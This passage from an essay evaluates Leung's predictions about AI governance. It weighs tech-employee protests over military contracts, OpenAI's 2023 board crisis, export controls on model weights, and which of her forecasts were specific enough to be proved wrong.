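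In 2018, over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google's privacy staff also helped to stop Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Leung thought these successes might be anomalies. Amazon employees failed to stop sales of the company's facial recognition system, Rekognition, to the police. Microsoft employees failed to end the company's work for the immigration authorities or its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Google withdrew from the JEDI competition, citing both its AI principles and its lack of some required certifications.

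Google's later decisions support Leung's prediction. In December 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of the contract that replaced JEDI, worth up to $9 billion in total. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Public statements have done no better at slowing development. In 2023 more than 30,000 people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, but no major laboratory paused.

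There are exceptions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Employees can have great power when they act together, though in this case they used it to restore the management and had the support of the company's largest investor. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after months of staff protests and a newspaper investigation into surveillance of Palestinians. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI still signed an agreement with the Pentagon, but tightened its wording on domestic surveillance within days.

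Employees seem to have less say over military work than they did in 2018. They seem to have more influence when their demands are narrow or when customers and the press are making the same demands. The test is flawed, though, because Leung defines researchers as people who work outside companies, whereas most of her evidence on AI concerns company employees, many of whom were not researchers. The employees' defeats are therefore weak evidence about the influence of university scientists.

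She also predicted that national security rules would restrict researchers directly, through visas, checks before publication and "deemed" exports. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The June 2026 letter restricted Anthropic's foreign employees in this way. Its legal basis was stronger for them than for ordinary customers, because access to the weights themselves probably counts as an export, as the Harvard Law Review accepts.

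### Which predictions could have failed

Leung's prediction about how companies would split over military work was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was partly wrong. Companies do differ in what they will sell to the military, but most well-known ones have still done military work. The predictions about researchers' influence and export controls could also have been proved wrong. The first gave a clear direction, although Leung offered no way to measure influence, and the second named a specific policy instrument.

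The other predictions are harder to judge. Leung gave no date by which legal limits, defence pressure or state control would increase, and didn't say how large an increase would count. Someone judging the prediction of growing control at the end of 2025, after the government had scrapped the rule on weights and eased the chip controls, might have called it wrong, but six months later it looked right. Leung also allowed for exceptions in which companies gain unprecedented power, the state gains far more control than predicted, or researchers organise and gain influence. Listing these was honest, but together they cover most of the ways she could have been wrong.

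A well-informed reader of the news in 2019 could have made most of the predictions without studying satellites or encryption. Congress had strengthened the government's powers over exports and foreign investment in August 2018, and the Commerce Department had published its list of AI technologies that November. The Pentagon had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Anduril was already working on Project Maven. Someone extending those trends would have predicted tighter government control, more military demand and companies willing to meet it.

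The historical cases helped most in predicting how much influence researchers would have. In 2018 the news was about employees forcing Google to retreat, but Leung predicted that researchers would lose influence, because she had found that their influence faded as earlier technologies matured. Someone could have reached the same conclusion without the historical cases, by noticing that high salaries would attract more people into AI and make each of them easier to replace. Leung mentions the growing supply herself. But few people were predicting a loss of influence at the time.

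History was less useful for predicting whether the government could control software. Encryption programs run on users' own computers, so the government's failure to contain them gave Leung no reason to expect that officials could take an AI model off the market by sending a letter to one company.
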